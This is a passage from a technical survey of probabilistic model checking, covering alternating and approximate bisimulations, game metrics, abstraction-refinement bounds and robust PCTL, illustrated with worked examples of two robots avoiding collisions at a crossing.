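The first inequality holds because the next-state distributions match and the claim is known for k steps. The second holds because x₁ is the best choice against every reply. Since y₂ was arbitrary, u(k + 1, t) ≤ u(k + 1, s). If robot 1 can guarantee a value of at most 0.049 in the abstract game, it can guarantee the same bound in the concrete one.

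The relation must allow mixed choices. If both robots had to choose deterministically, the two-door state would be equivalent to the same state with a third door added, since robot 2 could respond to any door robot 1 chose by either causing or avoiding a collision. By randomising, robot 1 can reduce the collision probability to 1/2 with two doors and to 1/3 with three. De Alfaro and colleagues use a pair of matching games with these values as a counterexample to the deterministic relation.

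Zhang and Pang prove preservation for formulas that combine labels and negated labels, by "and" and "or", with lower bounds on "next" and "until" that the coalition can enforce. For an alternating bisimulation, the formulas may contain negation anywhere. If "until" has no step bound, the probability bound must be strict ("more than p"), for a reason that they illustrate with a game of the following form. Robot 1 wants to pass a gate that robot 2 guards, and both act at the same time:

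| | Robot 2 holds | Robot 2 lunges |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits | they play again | robot 1 passes |
| Robot 1 runs | robot 1 passes | robot 2 catches it |

If robot 1 runs with probability 0.01 in every round, it passes with probability at least 0.99. Whenever robot 2 lunges, it catches robot 1 with probability 0.01, and if it never lunges, robot 1 eventually runs and passes. Lowering the probability of running brings the guarantee as close to 1 as desired. But robot 1 cannot guarantee exactly 1. To rule out being caught by a lunge, it could never run, and robot 2 could then hold forever. The proof needs a small margin between the bound and the best achievable value, which a strict bound provides.

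Zhang and Pang's theorem also covers formulas with an empty coalition, but that part is wrong. Suppose one state is an empty crossing, where no collision is possible, and another is a crossing where the robots collide if and only if both go. Either robot can prevent the collision in the second state by yielding, so all four steps of the definition succeed in both directions and the states are alternating bisimilar. Yet "no joint policy causes a collision" is true only of the empty crossing. An abstraction that preserves only what each robot can enforce may therefore hide accidents that happen only when both robots make a mistake.

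For designers who want both kinds of guarantee, *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca, 2014) defines combined simulation, which imposes the conditions of ordinary and alternating simulation on the same pairs of states. Checking the two relations separately would not be enough, because the pairs of next states that justify one relation may violate the other. The paper's algorithm takes quadratic time. However, the method covers only whether an event has probability 1 or positive probability, so it cannot establish a bound such as 0.05.

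### Distances between games

The game metric of de Alfaro and colleagues measures how much two states can differ, whereas a relation only holds between them or does not. The metric applies to games between two players who move at the same time. It equals the largest difference in value between the states for any formula of the quantitative μ-calculus. Each formula has a value between 0 and 1 in each state instead of a truth value. For example, one formula gives the highest probability with which player 1 can avoid a collision forever.

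Suppose the distance between an abstract and a concrete state is 0.01. If robot 1 can hold the collision probability at 0.03 in the abstract game, it can hold that probability at 0.04 or less in the concrete one.

The definition builds up the distance one step at a time. Start with d₀ = 0 for all pairs of states. Then let dₙ₊₁(s, t) be the larger of two numbers: the difference between the labels of s and t, and

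max over v of | V(v, s) − V(v, t) |.

The function v assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible next state, and the values of two states may differ by at most their distance dₙ. V(v, s) is the highest expected value that player 1 can guarantee after one step from s. The distances dₙ increase towards the game metric.

Let v be 0 for a collision and 1 otherwise. Robot 1 can guarantee an expected value of 1/2 in the two-door state and 0 in the state where robot 2 decides alone. No other v gives a larger gap, so the distance between the states is 1/2. The distance is the same for robot 2, because the highest probability of a collision that one player can guarantee and the highest probability of avoiding it that the other can guarantee always add up to 1.

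PCTL does not characterise this metric because PCTL formulas have thresholds. If the collision probability is 0.0499 in one state and 0.0501 in another, an upper bound of 0.05 holds in the first state and fails in the second, even if the distance between the states is very small. A PCTL bound therefore transfers only if the abstract game satisfies it with a margin at least as large as the distance.

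Earlier distances for MDPs measure how well one state can reproduce the next-state distributions of another. In an MDP, this gives the same result as comparing guaranteed values. With simultaneous moves it does not, as the following example shows. Each step leads to state w or state u, and the entries are the probabilities of w:

| | Player 2 plays f | Player 2 plays g |
|---|---|---|
| State s, player 1's only action | 0.3 | 0.7 |
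| State t, player 1 plays b | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| State t, player 1 plays c | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Player 1 is better off in t than in s, whichever outcome it wants. In s it can guarantee either w or u with probability 0.3. In t it can guarantee w with probability 0.4 by playing c, or u with probability 0.4 by playing b. But to reproduce the distributions of s, it would need a single mixture of b and c, with weight β on b, that keeps the probability of w between 0.3 and 0.7 against both replies. Against f, the probability of w is 0.4 − 0.3β, so β can be at most 1/3. Against g it is 0.9 − 0.3β, so β must be at least 2/3. No mixture meets both conditions, so the older distance is positive even though t is no worse than s for player 1 under any goal. The game metric avoids this problem by fixing v, which represents the goal, before the players choose.

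Alternating simulation also requires matching distributions, so it would reject this pair. It is sound but stricter than necessary, and much easier to compute than the exact game metric. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Alternating Simulation* (Zhang and Pang, 2011) gives a polynomial-time method for finding the largest such relation. According to *Algorithms for Game Metrics* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2008), computing the exact metric is at least as hard as computing the value of a simultaneous-move game in which one player tries to reach a target. For a game of size n, that paper's method for checking whether a distance is below a given number can take time of order n^(c·n⁵), where c is a constant.

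When agents take turns, one step of the distance computation takes only polynomial time. De Alfaro and colleagues also prove that the game metric equals its cooperative counterpart if the labels show whose turn it is. A designer whose robots move one at a time can then use ordinary bisimulation for coalition guarantees too.

### Lost detail as an extra player

A simulation replaces the detail lost in merging states with additional choices for the controller. The lowest collision probability in the abstract model may then be below the lowest in the concrete model, but a designer looking for a safe policy needs an upper bound on the concrete value.

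Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker solved this problem in 2006 by giving the additional choices to a second player. In each step, the second player picks a concrete state from the current merged state, and the controller then picks an action available there. Solving this game twice, with the second player first helping and then opposing the controller, gives a lower and an upper bound. If the controller wants to minimise the probability of a collision, the bounds for a merged state C that contains no collision are

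L(k + 1, C) = min over s in C of minₐ Σ P(s, a, D) · L(k, D),

U(k + 1, C) = max over s in C of minₐ Σ P(s, a, D) · U(k, D).

The sums are over the merged states D. The second player can pick any concrete state in C, so by induction on k, the lowest probability from each of these states lies between L(k, C) and U(k, C).

As an example, suppose exactly one robot must go at each crossing, and one of the two carries a heavy load. The load may move from one robot to the other between crossings, and the abstract game does not record who has it. The collision probabilities are:

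| | Robot 1 goes | Robot 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 has the load | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Robot 2 has the load | 0.005 | 0.02 |

If the controller always sends the robot without the load, the collision probability per crossing is 0.005 when robot 2 has the load and 0.01 when robot 1 has it. A helpful second player always gives the load to robot 2, so the probability of a collision within five crossings is 1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 0.025. A hostile second player always gives it to robot 1, which raises the probability to 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049. The lowest concrete probability is therefore between 0.025 and 0.049. This proves that some joint policy meets a bound of 0.05, but not whether any meets a bound of 0.03. Kattenbelt and colleagues later automated the next step, splitting merged states until the interval is narrow enough.

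The controller in this game moves after the second player, so its policy may depend on who has the load. If it observes only the merged state, it lacks that information, and its best policy is to send robot 1 with probability 0.4. The collision probability is then 0.014 per crossing, whoever has the load, and 0.068 over five crossings, which violates the bound. The interval limits what the best concrete policy can achieve, but a policy that uses only the abstract state may do worse than the interval's upper end.

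*Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Svoreňová, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) uses a similar game for systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, and for requirements that must hold with probability 1. The method sorts the possible starting states into three groups: those from which a controller can meet the requirement, those from which none can, and those the abstraction is too coarse to classify. It then refines the abstraction to classify more of the third group. States placed in the first two groups are classified correctly even if the procedure stops early.

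### Uncertain dynamics

The second player can also represent physical quantities whose exact values are unknown. In *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Badings and Abate (2025) extend alternating simulation to continuous-state models in which each transition is influenced by a disturbance that an adversary chooses from a given set. The disturbance might be an unknown drag coefficient, and they also mention multi-agent systems as a source of such uncertainty.

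Their definition follows the same four steps, with disturbances as the replies. For every abstract action there must be a concrete action such that, for every concrete disturbance, some abstract disturbance gives a matching distribution. They prove that any abstract policy then has a concrete version whose worst-case probability of meeting the requirement is at least as high as the abstract policy's. The concrete version must always pick one of the matching actions, so the theorem does not cover a network that picks any other action.

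Badings and Abate test the method on a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. The state consists of two position coordinates, the heading and the speed, and the abstraction divides it into 320,000 abstract states. They compare exact knowledge of the steering sensitivity and the drag coefficient with knowing only that each lies between 0.8 and 0.9:

| | Exact parameters | Parameters between 0.8 and 0.9 |
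|---|---|---|
| Transitions in the abstract model | 205 million | 354 million |
| Time to build and solve it | 14 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Guaranteed probability of success | 0.996 | 0.995 |

In 10,000 simulations with both parameters at 0.85, the vehicle succeeded every time under both policies. The bound for uncertain parameters is conservative because it allows the adversary to change the drag at every step, while a real vehicle's drag would stay roughly constant. Because of this conservatism, the abstraction became too imprecise to give a useful guarantee when Badings and Abate widened the range to between 0.7 and 1.0.

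### Equilibria that disappear in the quotient

A coalition guarantee holds whatever the opponents do. Agents that learn to pursue their own rewards may behave more predictably and settle into a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If they do, it is enough to know that the equilibria are safe. But Gutierrez, Harrenstein, Perelli and Wooldridge showed in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2017) that bisimilar games can have different equilibria.

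Suppose two robots wait at a crossing, and each wants to be the one that crosses. A third agent, the dispatcher, wants neither to move. If either robot moves, the dispatcher must let one of them cross. The concrete game has a separate state for each case, "robot 1 moved" and "robot 2 moved". The two states have the same labels, and the dispatcher has the same choices in both, so they are bisimilar and the quotient merges them.

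In the concrete game, the dispatcher can plan that if one robot moves, the other gets to cross. Neither robot then gains by moving, so waiting is an equilibrium. In the quotient, the dispatcher knows only that a robot moved, not which one. If its plan gives robot 1 any chance of crossing, robot 1 gains by moving. Otherwise, robot 2 gains by moving. The quotient therefore has no equilibrium in which both robots wait, although it satisfies the same PCTL formulas as the concrete game.

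Agents can also use the difference between bisimilar states to coordinate. Suppose two robots meet once, in the left or the right lane with equal probability, and the lanes are bisimilar. Each robot would most like to go alone, and would rather yield than collide. The rule "robot 1 goes if they meet in the left lane, and robot 2 goes if they meet in the right" is an equilibrium in which each robot goes with probability 1/2 and they never both go. The quotient merges the two lanes, so the robots cannot use this rule there. If each robot instead goes independently with probability 1/2, both go with probability 1/4.

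Gutierrez and colleagues find that, even without random transitions, one of two bisimilar games can have an equilibrium while the other has none. This can happen because policies can act differently in bisimilar states. If policies may depend only on the actions taken so far, may depend only on the labels seen so far, or must treat bisimilar histories alike, then either both games have an equilibrium or neither does. Neural networks that receive raw sensor readings need not obey any of these restrictions.

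### Agents that cannot see the abstract state

All the policies so far depend on the full state or the full abstract state, but separate agents may each see only part of it. Suppose each robot's battery is low or full with probability 1/2, independently at every crossing, and each robot can read only its own battery. The designer verifies an abstract policy that lets the robot with the lower battery go, or robot 1 if the batteries are equal. Exactly one robot goes at each crossing, so the probability of a collision within five crossings is 0.049.

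The robots cannot carry out this policy. When robot 1 has a full battery, it should go if robot 2's is also full and yield if it is low, but it cannot tell which. Robot 2 has the same problem when its battery is low. Suppose each robot copies the policy as closely as it can, by taking every action as often as the policy would, given its own battery level. In the two uncertain cases it then goes with probability 1/2:

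| Robot 1's battery | Robot 2's battery | Robot 1 goes | Robot 2 goes | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | always | half the time | 0.055 |
| Low | Full | always | never | 0.01 |
| Full | Low | half the time | half the time | 0.03 |
| Full | Full | half the time | never | 0.005 |

The average is 0.025 per crossing, and the probability of a collision within five crossings rises to 0.119. The robots could still meet the bound by always letting robot 1 go, but that policy ignores the batteries.

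This failure occurs even if the abstract and concrete games are exactly bisimilar, because bisimulation matches policies that use the full state. Adding each robot's observations to the labels would stop the quotient from merging states with different observations, but a model checker could still choose a policy that uses both robots' observations together.

Limited observation only removes policies, so an upper bound that covers all joint policies still holds. A claim that some joint policy meets the bound may fail, and so may a coalition guarantee if the coalition's members have to share information or coordinate their random choices. To support such claims, the designer must restrict the search to policies that each robot can carry out with its own sensors, or let the robots communicate and include the communication in the model.

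## Proofs about approximate abstractions: how the error grows

Small errors in a model's probabilities can break an exact bisimulation. *Robust PCTL Model Checking* (D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen, 2012) illustrates this with the dice game craps. A player who needs a 4 to win is bisimilar to one who needs a 10, because the two numbers are equally likely. If the model's probabilities contain slight, independent errors, the two states are no longer bisimilar. Rounding the probabilities to three decimals gives a model that matches the true game only up to a tolerance of 0.002. An approximate relation can still relate such states, but the errors in each step may add up over a run.

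### Nearly equal states

Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced the standard approximate relation in 2008. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, compare it with several alternatives. A reflexive and symmetric relation R on the states of a Markov chain is an ε-bisimulation if any two related states s and t meet two conditions:

- L(s) = L(t);
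- P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε for every set A of states, where R(A) contains every state related to a member of A.

If states s and t are ε-bisimilar, then for anything s can do in one step, t can do something similar with a probability at most ε lower. When ε = 0, ε-bisimilarity is the same as bisimilarity.

Suppose two robots follow the go/yield policy and stay in the lane where they start. The collision probability per crossing is 0.010 in the left lane and 0.012 in the right, so the lanes are 0.002-bisimilar but not bisimilar. If a designer merges them and uses the left lane's probability, the quotient is the familiar chain with states "clear" and "collision". The right lane is then 0.002-bisimilar to "clear".

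Unlike exact bisimulation, ε-bisimilarity is not transitive. If s and t differ by ε₁, and t and u by ε₂, then s and u may differ by as much as ε₁ + ε₂. In a building with six lanes whose collision probabilities are 0.010, 0.012 and so on up to 0.020, each lane is 0.002-bisimilar to the next. Merging neighbours one after another puts all six into one state. If that state uses the first lane's probability, the quotient gives a collision probability of 0.049 over five crossings, while the true value for the last lane is 0.096. Spork and colleagues give a more extreme example, a chain of states in which the first never moves to a given target and the last always does, although neighbours differ by only 1/n.

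A designer therefore has to compare all the states in a block, not only neighbours. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context* (Bian and Abate, 2017) gives a sufficient condition for ε-bisimilarity. Any two states in a block must have the same labels, and their probabilities of moving into any union of blocks must differ by at most ε. If the quotient copies the probabilities of one representative from each block, every concrete state is ε-bisimilar to its abstract state. For the six lanes, this condition gives the correct tolerance of 0.010.

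Finding good blocks is harder than in the exact case. An algorithm can compute which of n states are ε-bisimilar in time of order n⁷, but the result need not divide the states into classes. Spork and colleagues study two stricter relations that do. One is an ε-bisimulation that is also transitive. The other, ε-perturbed bisimulation, relates states that become exactly bisimilar after changing each state's outgoing probabilities by at most ε in total. For the two lanes, such a change moves both collision probabilities to 0.011. Deciding whether two chains are related in either of these ways is NP-complete, although checking a proposed partition takes only polynomial time. Greedily merging similar pairs can produce a poor quotient. Spork and colleagues cite a chain, due to Kiefer and Tang, where an unlucky merging order gives a quotient that needs a tolerance of at least 1/4.

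### The error over k steps

If two states are ε-bisimilar, the probability of any event that depends only on the labels seen in the first k steps differs between them by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ,

which is never more than kε. Bian and Abate prove this by induction on k, but a shorter argument runs both systems on the same random numbers.

Suppose we draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 before each crossing. The robots in the quotient collide if the number is below 0.010, and the robots in the right lane collide if it is below 0.012. The two systems behave differently only if the number falls between these values, which has probability 0.002. They therefore behave the same at all five crossings with probability 0.998⁵.

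The same method works for every ε-bisimulation. Spork and colleagues show that one can always draw the next states of two related states together, so that each follows its own transition probabilities and the new states are related with probability at least 1 − ε. The two runs therefore stay related for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Related runs show the same labels, so an event defined by the labels of these steps can occur in one run but not the other only if the runs stop being related.

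No smaller bound holds in general. Bian and Abate compare a state that never changes with one that moves to a state labelled *a* with probability ε at each step. The probability of seeing *a* within k steps is 0 from the first state and exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ from the second. An abstraction that treats a slightly dangerous crossing as perfectly safe makes an error of this size.

For the two robots, the quotient satisfies P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision] with a collision probability of 0.0490. With ε = 0.002, the bound adds 1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 0.00996, which allows a probability of up to 0.0590 in the right lane. This exceeds 0.05, so the bound does not guarantee the property for that lane. The true probability there is 1 − 0.988⁵ ≈ 0.0586, so the right lane violates the property even though the quotient satisfies it. The bound overestimates the lane's risk by only 0.0004.

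The failure is easy to overlook because the two systems are similar. Bian and Abate also interpret their bound as a guessing game in which a fair coin selects one of two systems, and an observer watches k steps and guesses which one it is. For the quotient and the right lane, even the best observer is right with probability at most 0.505 after five crossings. But the quotient satisfies the property by a margin of only 0.001, so a difference this small is enough to reverse the answer. For the quotient to prove the property for the right lane, ε would have to be just under 0.0002.

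The bound can also be very loose, since it covers every event and every pair of ε-bisimilar states. Bian and Abate test it on a weather model with continuous humidity. They divide the humidity range into 1,000 intervals and compute the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The abstract model gives 0.3654 and an exact calculation gives 0.3658. By their theorem, 1,000 intervals guarantee ε = 0.002 and an error of at most 0.006, which is about 15 times the actual error. (They state 0.003, which assumes half that ε.)

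For models with smoothly varying probability densities, Bian and Abate show how small the cells of a grid must be for a given ε. Halving ε halves the permitted diameter of a cell, so in d dimensions it multiplies the number of cells by about 2ᵈ. Two robots that each have two position coordinates, a heading and a speed form an eight-dimensional system, so halving ε requires about 256 times as many cells.

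### Properties without a step bound

As k grows, the k-step bound approaches 1. Without further assumptions, nothing better is possible for properties such as "eventually reach the goal". Spork and colleagues give an example with three states that are pairwise ε-bisimilar but reach the goal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, however small the positive number ε is. Transitions of the following kind produce these values:

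| State | Transitions | Probability of ever reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | stays where it is | 0 |
| s₂ | moves to the goal with probability ε, otherwise stays | 1 |
| s₀ | moves to s₁ or s₂ with probability 1/2 each | 1/2 |

In a single step, these states differ only in their probability of reaching the goal, which is at most ε. But s₂ eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, while s₁ never reaches it. At ε = 0, all three probabilities would be 0. The same kind of jump makes the usual bisimilarity distance discontinuous.

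The remedy is to give a separate label to dead ends, the states from which the goal is out of reach. Here s₁ is a dead end, so the new label separates it from the other two. It also separates s₀ from s₂ if ε is below 1/2, because only s₀ can move to a dead end. Let N be the number of steps until a run reaches the goal or a dead end. For ε-bisimilar states s and t, the probabilities of ever reaching the goal then differ by at most

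ε · E(N),

where E(N) is the expected value of N from either state. Model checkers usually identify the dead ends anyway before they compute such probabilities. The bound goes back to a more general result for controllers by Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*.

This bound also follows from using shared random numbers for the runs. The runs can separate at step n only if they have not already finished, and in that case they separate with probability at most ε. The probability that they ever separate is therefore at most ε times the sum of Pr(N ≥ n) over all n ≥ 1, and this sum equals E(N).

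Suppose that in the quotient, after each crossing, the robots finish their shift and dock with probability 0.09, collide with probability 0.01 and otherwise continue. Here "collision" is the goal and "docked" is a dead end with its own label. In the right lane, the robots dock with probability 0.088 and collide with probability 0.012. A shift lasts ten crossings on average in both models, so the probabilities of ever colliding can differ by at most 0.002 × 10 = 0.02. They are 0.10 and 0.12, so the difference equals the bound. Spork and colleagues use a chain of the same form to show that no smaller bound holds in general.

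Even this bound is large when waits are long. Suppose two robots wait at a crossing until they either collide or dock. In one model, they collide with probability 0.001 per step and dock with probability 0.003, and in the other these probabilities are swapped. The models are 0.002-bisimilar, but the robots eventually collide with probability 0.25 in the first and 0.75 in the second. The expected wait is 250 steps, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the actual difference. Spork and colleagues also define approximate versions of stutter bisimulation, which compare the probabilities of leaving a class by each exit instead of the probabilities in one step. Such a relation needs a tolerance of 0.5 for these two models because it compares only the outcomes.

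### Robust PCTL

The k-step bound limits the error in one probability. A PCTL formula may contain further formulas with thresholds of their own, and there a small error can have a large effect. Consider

P≤0.1 [F≤5 ¬P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision]],

which limits the probability of entering a state where the five-crossing risk exceeds 0.05. In the quotient, "clear" has a risk of 0.0490, so the only such state is "collision", and the robots enter it with probability 0.0490. The formula is true. In the right lane, the starting state itself has a risk of 0.0586, so the probability of being in such a state within five steps is 1. An error of 0.002 per step has changed the outer probability from 0.049 to 1.

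D'Innocenzo and colleagues avoid this by requiring a margin at every threshold. They build a strengthened version of a formula Φ, with thresholds that are harder to meet, and a relaxed version, with easier thresholds. Negation exchanges the two, since ¬Φ becomes harder to satisfy when Φ becomes easier. The thresholds move by ε for "next" and by the largest difference between related states for "until". A formula is ε-robust if every state either satisfies the strengthened version or fails the relaxed one, and the same holds for each subformula. Two related states then either both satisfy the formula or both fail it.

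With a margin of 0.00996, the five-crossing property has a threshold of 0.04004 when strengthened and 0.05996 when relaxed. The quotient's value of 0.0490 lies between them, so the property is not robust, and its truth in the quotient does not establish whether it holds in the right lane. If the designer can accept a threshold of 0.06, the strengthened threshold becomes 0.05004. The quotient meets this threshold, which guarantees that the right lane satisfies the weaker property, and the right lane's actual value is consistent with this.

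The difficulty lies in the relation that D'Innocenzo and colleagues use, approximate probabilistic bisimulation, or ε-APB. It compares the probabilities P(s, A) and P(t, A) of moving into a set A only when A is closed, meaning that it contains every state related to any of its members. Spork and colleagues show with an example adapted from Bian and Abate that this condition is too weak. For the robots, the example might have 501 kinds of floor, with collision probabilities rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002. Neighbouring floors are related, so every closed set that contains one floor contains them all. One starting state always leads to the safest floor and another always leads to the most dangerous. Both move into the set of all floors with probability 1, so a 0.002-APB can relate them. Yet the probability of a collision within two steps is 0 from the first state and 1 from the second.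 No run from either state visits the 499 floors in between, which only link the two extremes in the relation. An ε-bisimulation cannot relate these starting states for any ε below 1, because it also compares the probabilities of moving into sets that contain only some of the floors.

The example also refutes a formula that D'Innocenzo and colleagues derive for the largest difference between related states after k steps. For two steps, the formula gives about 0.009 here, but the true difference is 1. The error in their proof is that it groups states by closed set inside a sum with both positive and negative terms. Their preservation theorem still holds if the margin for "until" is the true largest difference, computed in a chain that stops once the outcome of "until" is settled. A designer who starts from an ε-bisimulation can use 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ as the margin.

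### Weakening the formula instead

If a formula is not robust, the theorem gives no answer at all. Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino (2023), in *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL*, always obtain one, but for a weaker formula. They evaluate every "until" with the same step bound n and relax all thresholds by the same amount. If a state satisfies a formula and another state is ε-bisimilar to it for long enough, the second state satisfies the formula with its thresholds relaxed by

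ε · (n·u + x + 1),

where u and x are the greatest depths to which "until" and "next" are nested.

For the five-crossing property, n = 5, u = 1 and x = 0, so the right lane satisfies the bound 0.05 + 6 × 0.002 = 0.062. This is slightly worse than the 0.0590 from the k-step bound. The advantage appears with nested formulas. The formula about risky states has u = 2, which gives an error of 0.022, so the right lane satisfies

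P≤0.122 [F≤5 ¬P≤0.072 [F≤5 collision]].

The original formula is false there. The theorem shows only that the robots are unlikely to enter a state with a risk above 0.072, which may be all the designer needs to know.

The relation of Bartoletti and colleagues also compares states for only a limited number of steps, which matters for systems that are similar at first and diverge later. They compare a padlock that nobody can open with one that has a five-digit code, which an attacker tries to guess without repeats. An attacker who reaches the last of the 100,000 possible codes is certain to succeed, so the two padlocks are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below 1. Over the first 1,000 guesses, however, they are similar up to about 0.00001 per step. The theorem then limits the probability of a break-in during those guesses to 0.0101, and the true value is 0.01. The same approach might suit a robot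 whose brakes wear out slowly, with a guarantee that covers only the time until the next inspection.

### Models with choices

D'Innocenzo and colleagues prove their theorem for finite Markov chains, and Bartoletti and colleagues prove theirs for chains with countably many states. Both theorems apply to a game only after fixing a joint policy turns it into a chain. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) extends the k-step bound to Markov chains where the time between events is random, but these chains also have no choices.

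Bian and Abate note that their results carry over to MDPs if the conditions hold for every action. When each joint action has nearly the same effect in both models, the k-step bound applies to every policy, and a guarantee that covers all policies transfers if its margin is large enough.

Designing a controller requires only a one-directional relation, because the concrete model has to imitate just the actions that the abstract controller uses. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations and policy refinement* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) defines such a relation, along with a rule that translates every abstract action into a concrete one. The translation may depend on both the abstract and the concrete state. After a translated action, the next states must again be related with probability at least 1 − ε. Every abstract controller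 then has a concrete version, and the probability of any k-step event differs between the two by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

Their relation allows a second kind of error, a distance between the outputs of the two models, such as a robot's position in each. To rule out a collision with an obstacle, the designer enlarges the obstacle by that distance in the abstract model. Haesaert and Soudjani simulate a robot that has to collect and deliver a package without hitting anything. The concrete controller adds the difference between the abstract and real positions to each movement, which cancels the error from the previous step. The positions then stay within 0.6 of each other, and the error in probability is zero. All the simulated runs succeeded, but three runs from each of two starting points are too few to test the guaranteed probability well.

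For long horizons, Haesaert and Soudjani include the error in the calculation itself instead of adding it at the end. To find a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal, they subtract ε in every round of value iteration and replace negative results with zero. The total loss is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run reaches the goal or a state from which it never can. Adding ε in every round gives an upper bound. If the abstract model can match every concrete action, an upper bound on the collision probability computed this way holds for all policies, as with an exact simulation.

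For the chain of the go/yield policy, the upper bound follows the recursion

x(k + 1) = 0.01 + 0.99 · x(k) + 0.002, with x(0) = 0.

The results for the right lane are:

| Crossings | Quotient | Quotient plus k-step bound | Error added in every round | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0490 | 0.0590 | 0.0588 | 0.0586 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 0.221 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.815 | 0.761 | 0.701 |

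The recursion is closer to the true value because it stops adding errors once the robots have collided. It is still too high because it adds 0.002 to the probability of a collision without subtracting the same amount from the probability of continuing.

As in the exact case, the guarantee for a refined controller does not apply to a trained network that breaks the translation rule, and ε does not measure the error this causes.

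### Margin, tolerance and horizon

For a property with a single threshold, the margin is the distance between that threshold and the probability computed in the abstract model. By these results, a property with a step bound k transfers if its margin is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With a margin of 0.01, ε can be at most about 0.002 for 5 steps, 0.0001 for 100 steps and 0.00001 for 1,000 steps. Without a step bound, the margin must be at least ε · E(N), where E(N) is the expected number of steps to the goal or a dead end.

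A verification report should therefore state the margin, ε and the horizon together, because a reader cannot tell whether the right lane is safe just from knowing that the abstract game satisfies P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision]. If the report adds that the collision probability is 0.0490 over five crossings and that ε = 0.002, the reader can work out that the margin is about 0.001, a tenth of what the transfer requires.

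## Counterexamples and benchmark measurements: equivalences that a tiny error destroys

An ε-bisimulation bounds the consequences of a known difference between two models. But when a designer estimates a model from data, two states may be exactly bisimilar in the estimated model, so that the software merges them, even though their true probabilities differ slightly. Such an error has a small effect for some pairs of states, but for others an arbitrarily small error can make their long-run behaviour completely different.

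### The bisimilarity distance

Run two copies of a Markov chain side by side, one from state s and one from state t. Each copy follows its own transition probabilities, but we can choose how to pair their moves, for example by letting both use the same random numbers. The bisimilarity distance δ(s, t) is the smallest probability, over all pairings, that the copies are ever in states with different labels at the same time. Formally, it is the least solution of

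δ(s, t) = 1 if L(s) ≠ L(t), and otherwise δ(s, t) = min over ω of Σ ω(u, v) · δ(u, v),

where ω ranges over the joint distributions of next states that give each copy its correct probabilities. The distance is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar. In a Markov chain it equals the game metric of de Alfaro and colleagues, so it also limits how much the probability of an eventual collision can differ between s and t.

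In the quotient, the robots that dock at the end of their shift do so with probability 0.09 per crossing and collide with probability 0.01. In the right lane, these probabilities are 0.088 and 0.012. Under the best pairing, both copies collide with probability 0.01, both dock with probability 0.088 and both continue with probability 0.9. In the remaining 0.002 of cases, one docks and the other collides. The distance is therefore 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02, which is also the difference between the two probabilities of ever colliding.

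If the robots never dock, a collision eventually happens with probability 1 in both models, but the distance is still 0.002 / 0.012 = 1/6 because it also counts runs in which one copy collides earlier than the other.

### A jump from 0 to 1

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) shows the jump in distance with a pair of states like s₁ and s₂ in the example about properties without a step bound. One state loops forever, and the other escapes to a differently labelled state with probability ε per step. Their distance is 0 when ε = 0, but it is 1 for every positive ε because no pairing can keep the labels equal forever.

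Two robots that always yield are in the looping state. This is the safest of the joint policies, but its long-run guarantee is the most fragile. If a software fault makes the robots collide with probability one in a million per crossing, the probability of a collision is about 0.000005 within five crossings, 0.63 within a million, and 1 if the number of crossings is unlimited.

Such an escape can easily be missing from the data. If the true collision probability is 1 in 10,000 per crossing, a log of 10,000 crossings has a 0.37 probability of containing no collisions. A designer who uses observed frequencies would then set the collision probability to 0 in the model.

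The distance can jump even if the error adds no new transition. *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes*, by Jaeger, Mao and colleagues, compares endless tosses of a fair coin and a slightly biased one. The distance between the two coins is 1, however small the bias, because a long enough series of tosses reveals which coin produced it. If the biased coin shows tails with probability 0.51, the probability of more than 50,500 tails in 100,000 tosses is below 0.001 for the fair coin and above 0.999 for the biased one.

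### Robust bisimilarity

Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if some pairing makes the two copies meet in the same state, not just in bisimilar states, with probability 1.

The two lanes of the crossing show the difference. Suppose both lanes have the same collision probabilities, so that they are bisimilar under either policy below, and "collision" is a single state that both lanes share:

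| Joint policy | Robots change lanes at random | Robots stay in their lane |
|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | robust: the copies meet in a lane | not robust: the copies never meet |
| One goes, the other yields | robust: the copies meet in a lane or in "collision" | robust: the copies meet in "collision" |

If the robots change lanes with the probabilities used earlier (0.8 and 0.3 for moving to the left lane), copies that yield in different lanes can be made to meet with probability 1/2 at each crossing. If the robots instead stay in their lanes and always yield, the copies never meet, and an error in one lane can eventually make their labels differ.

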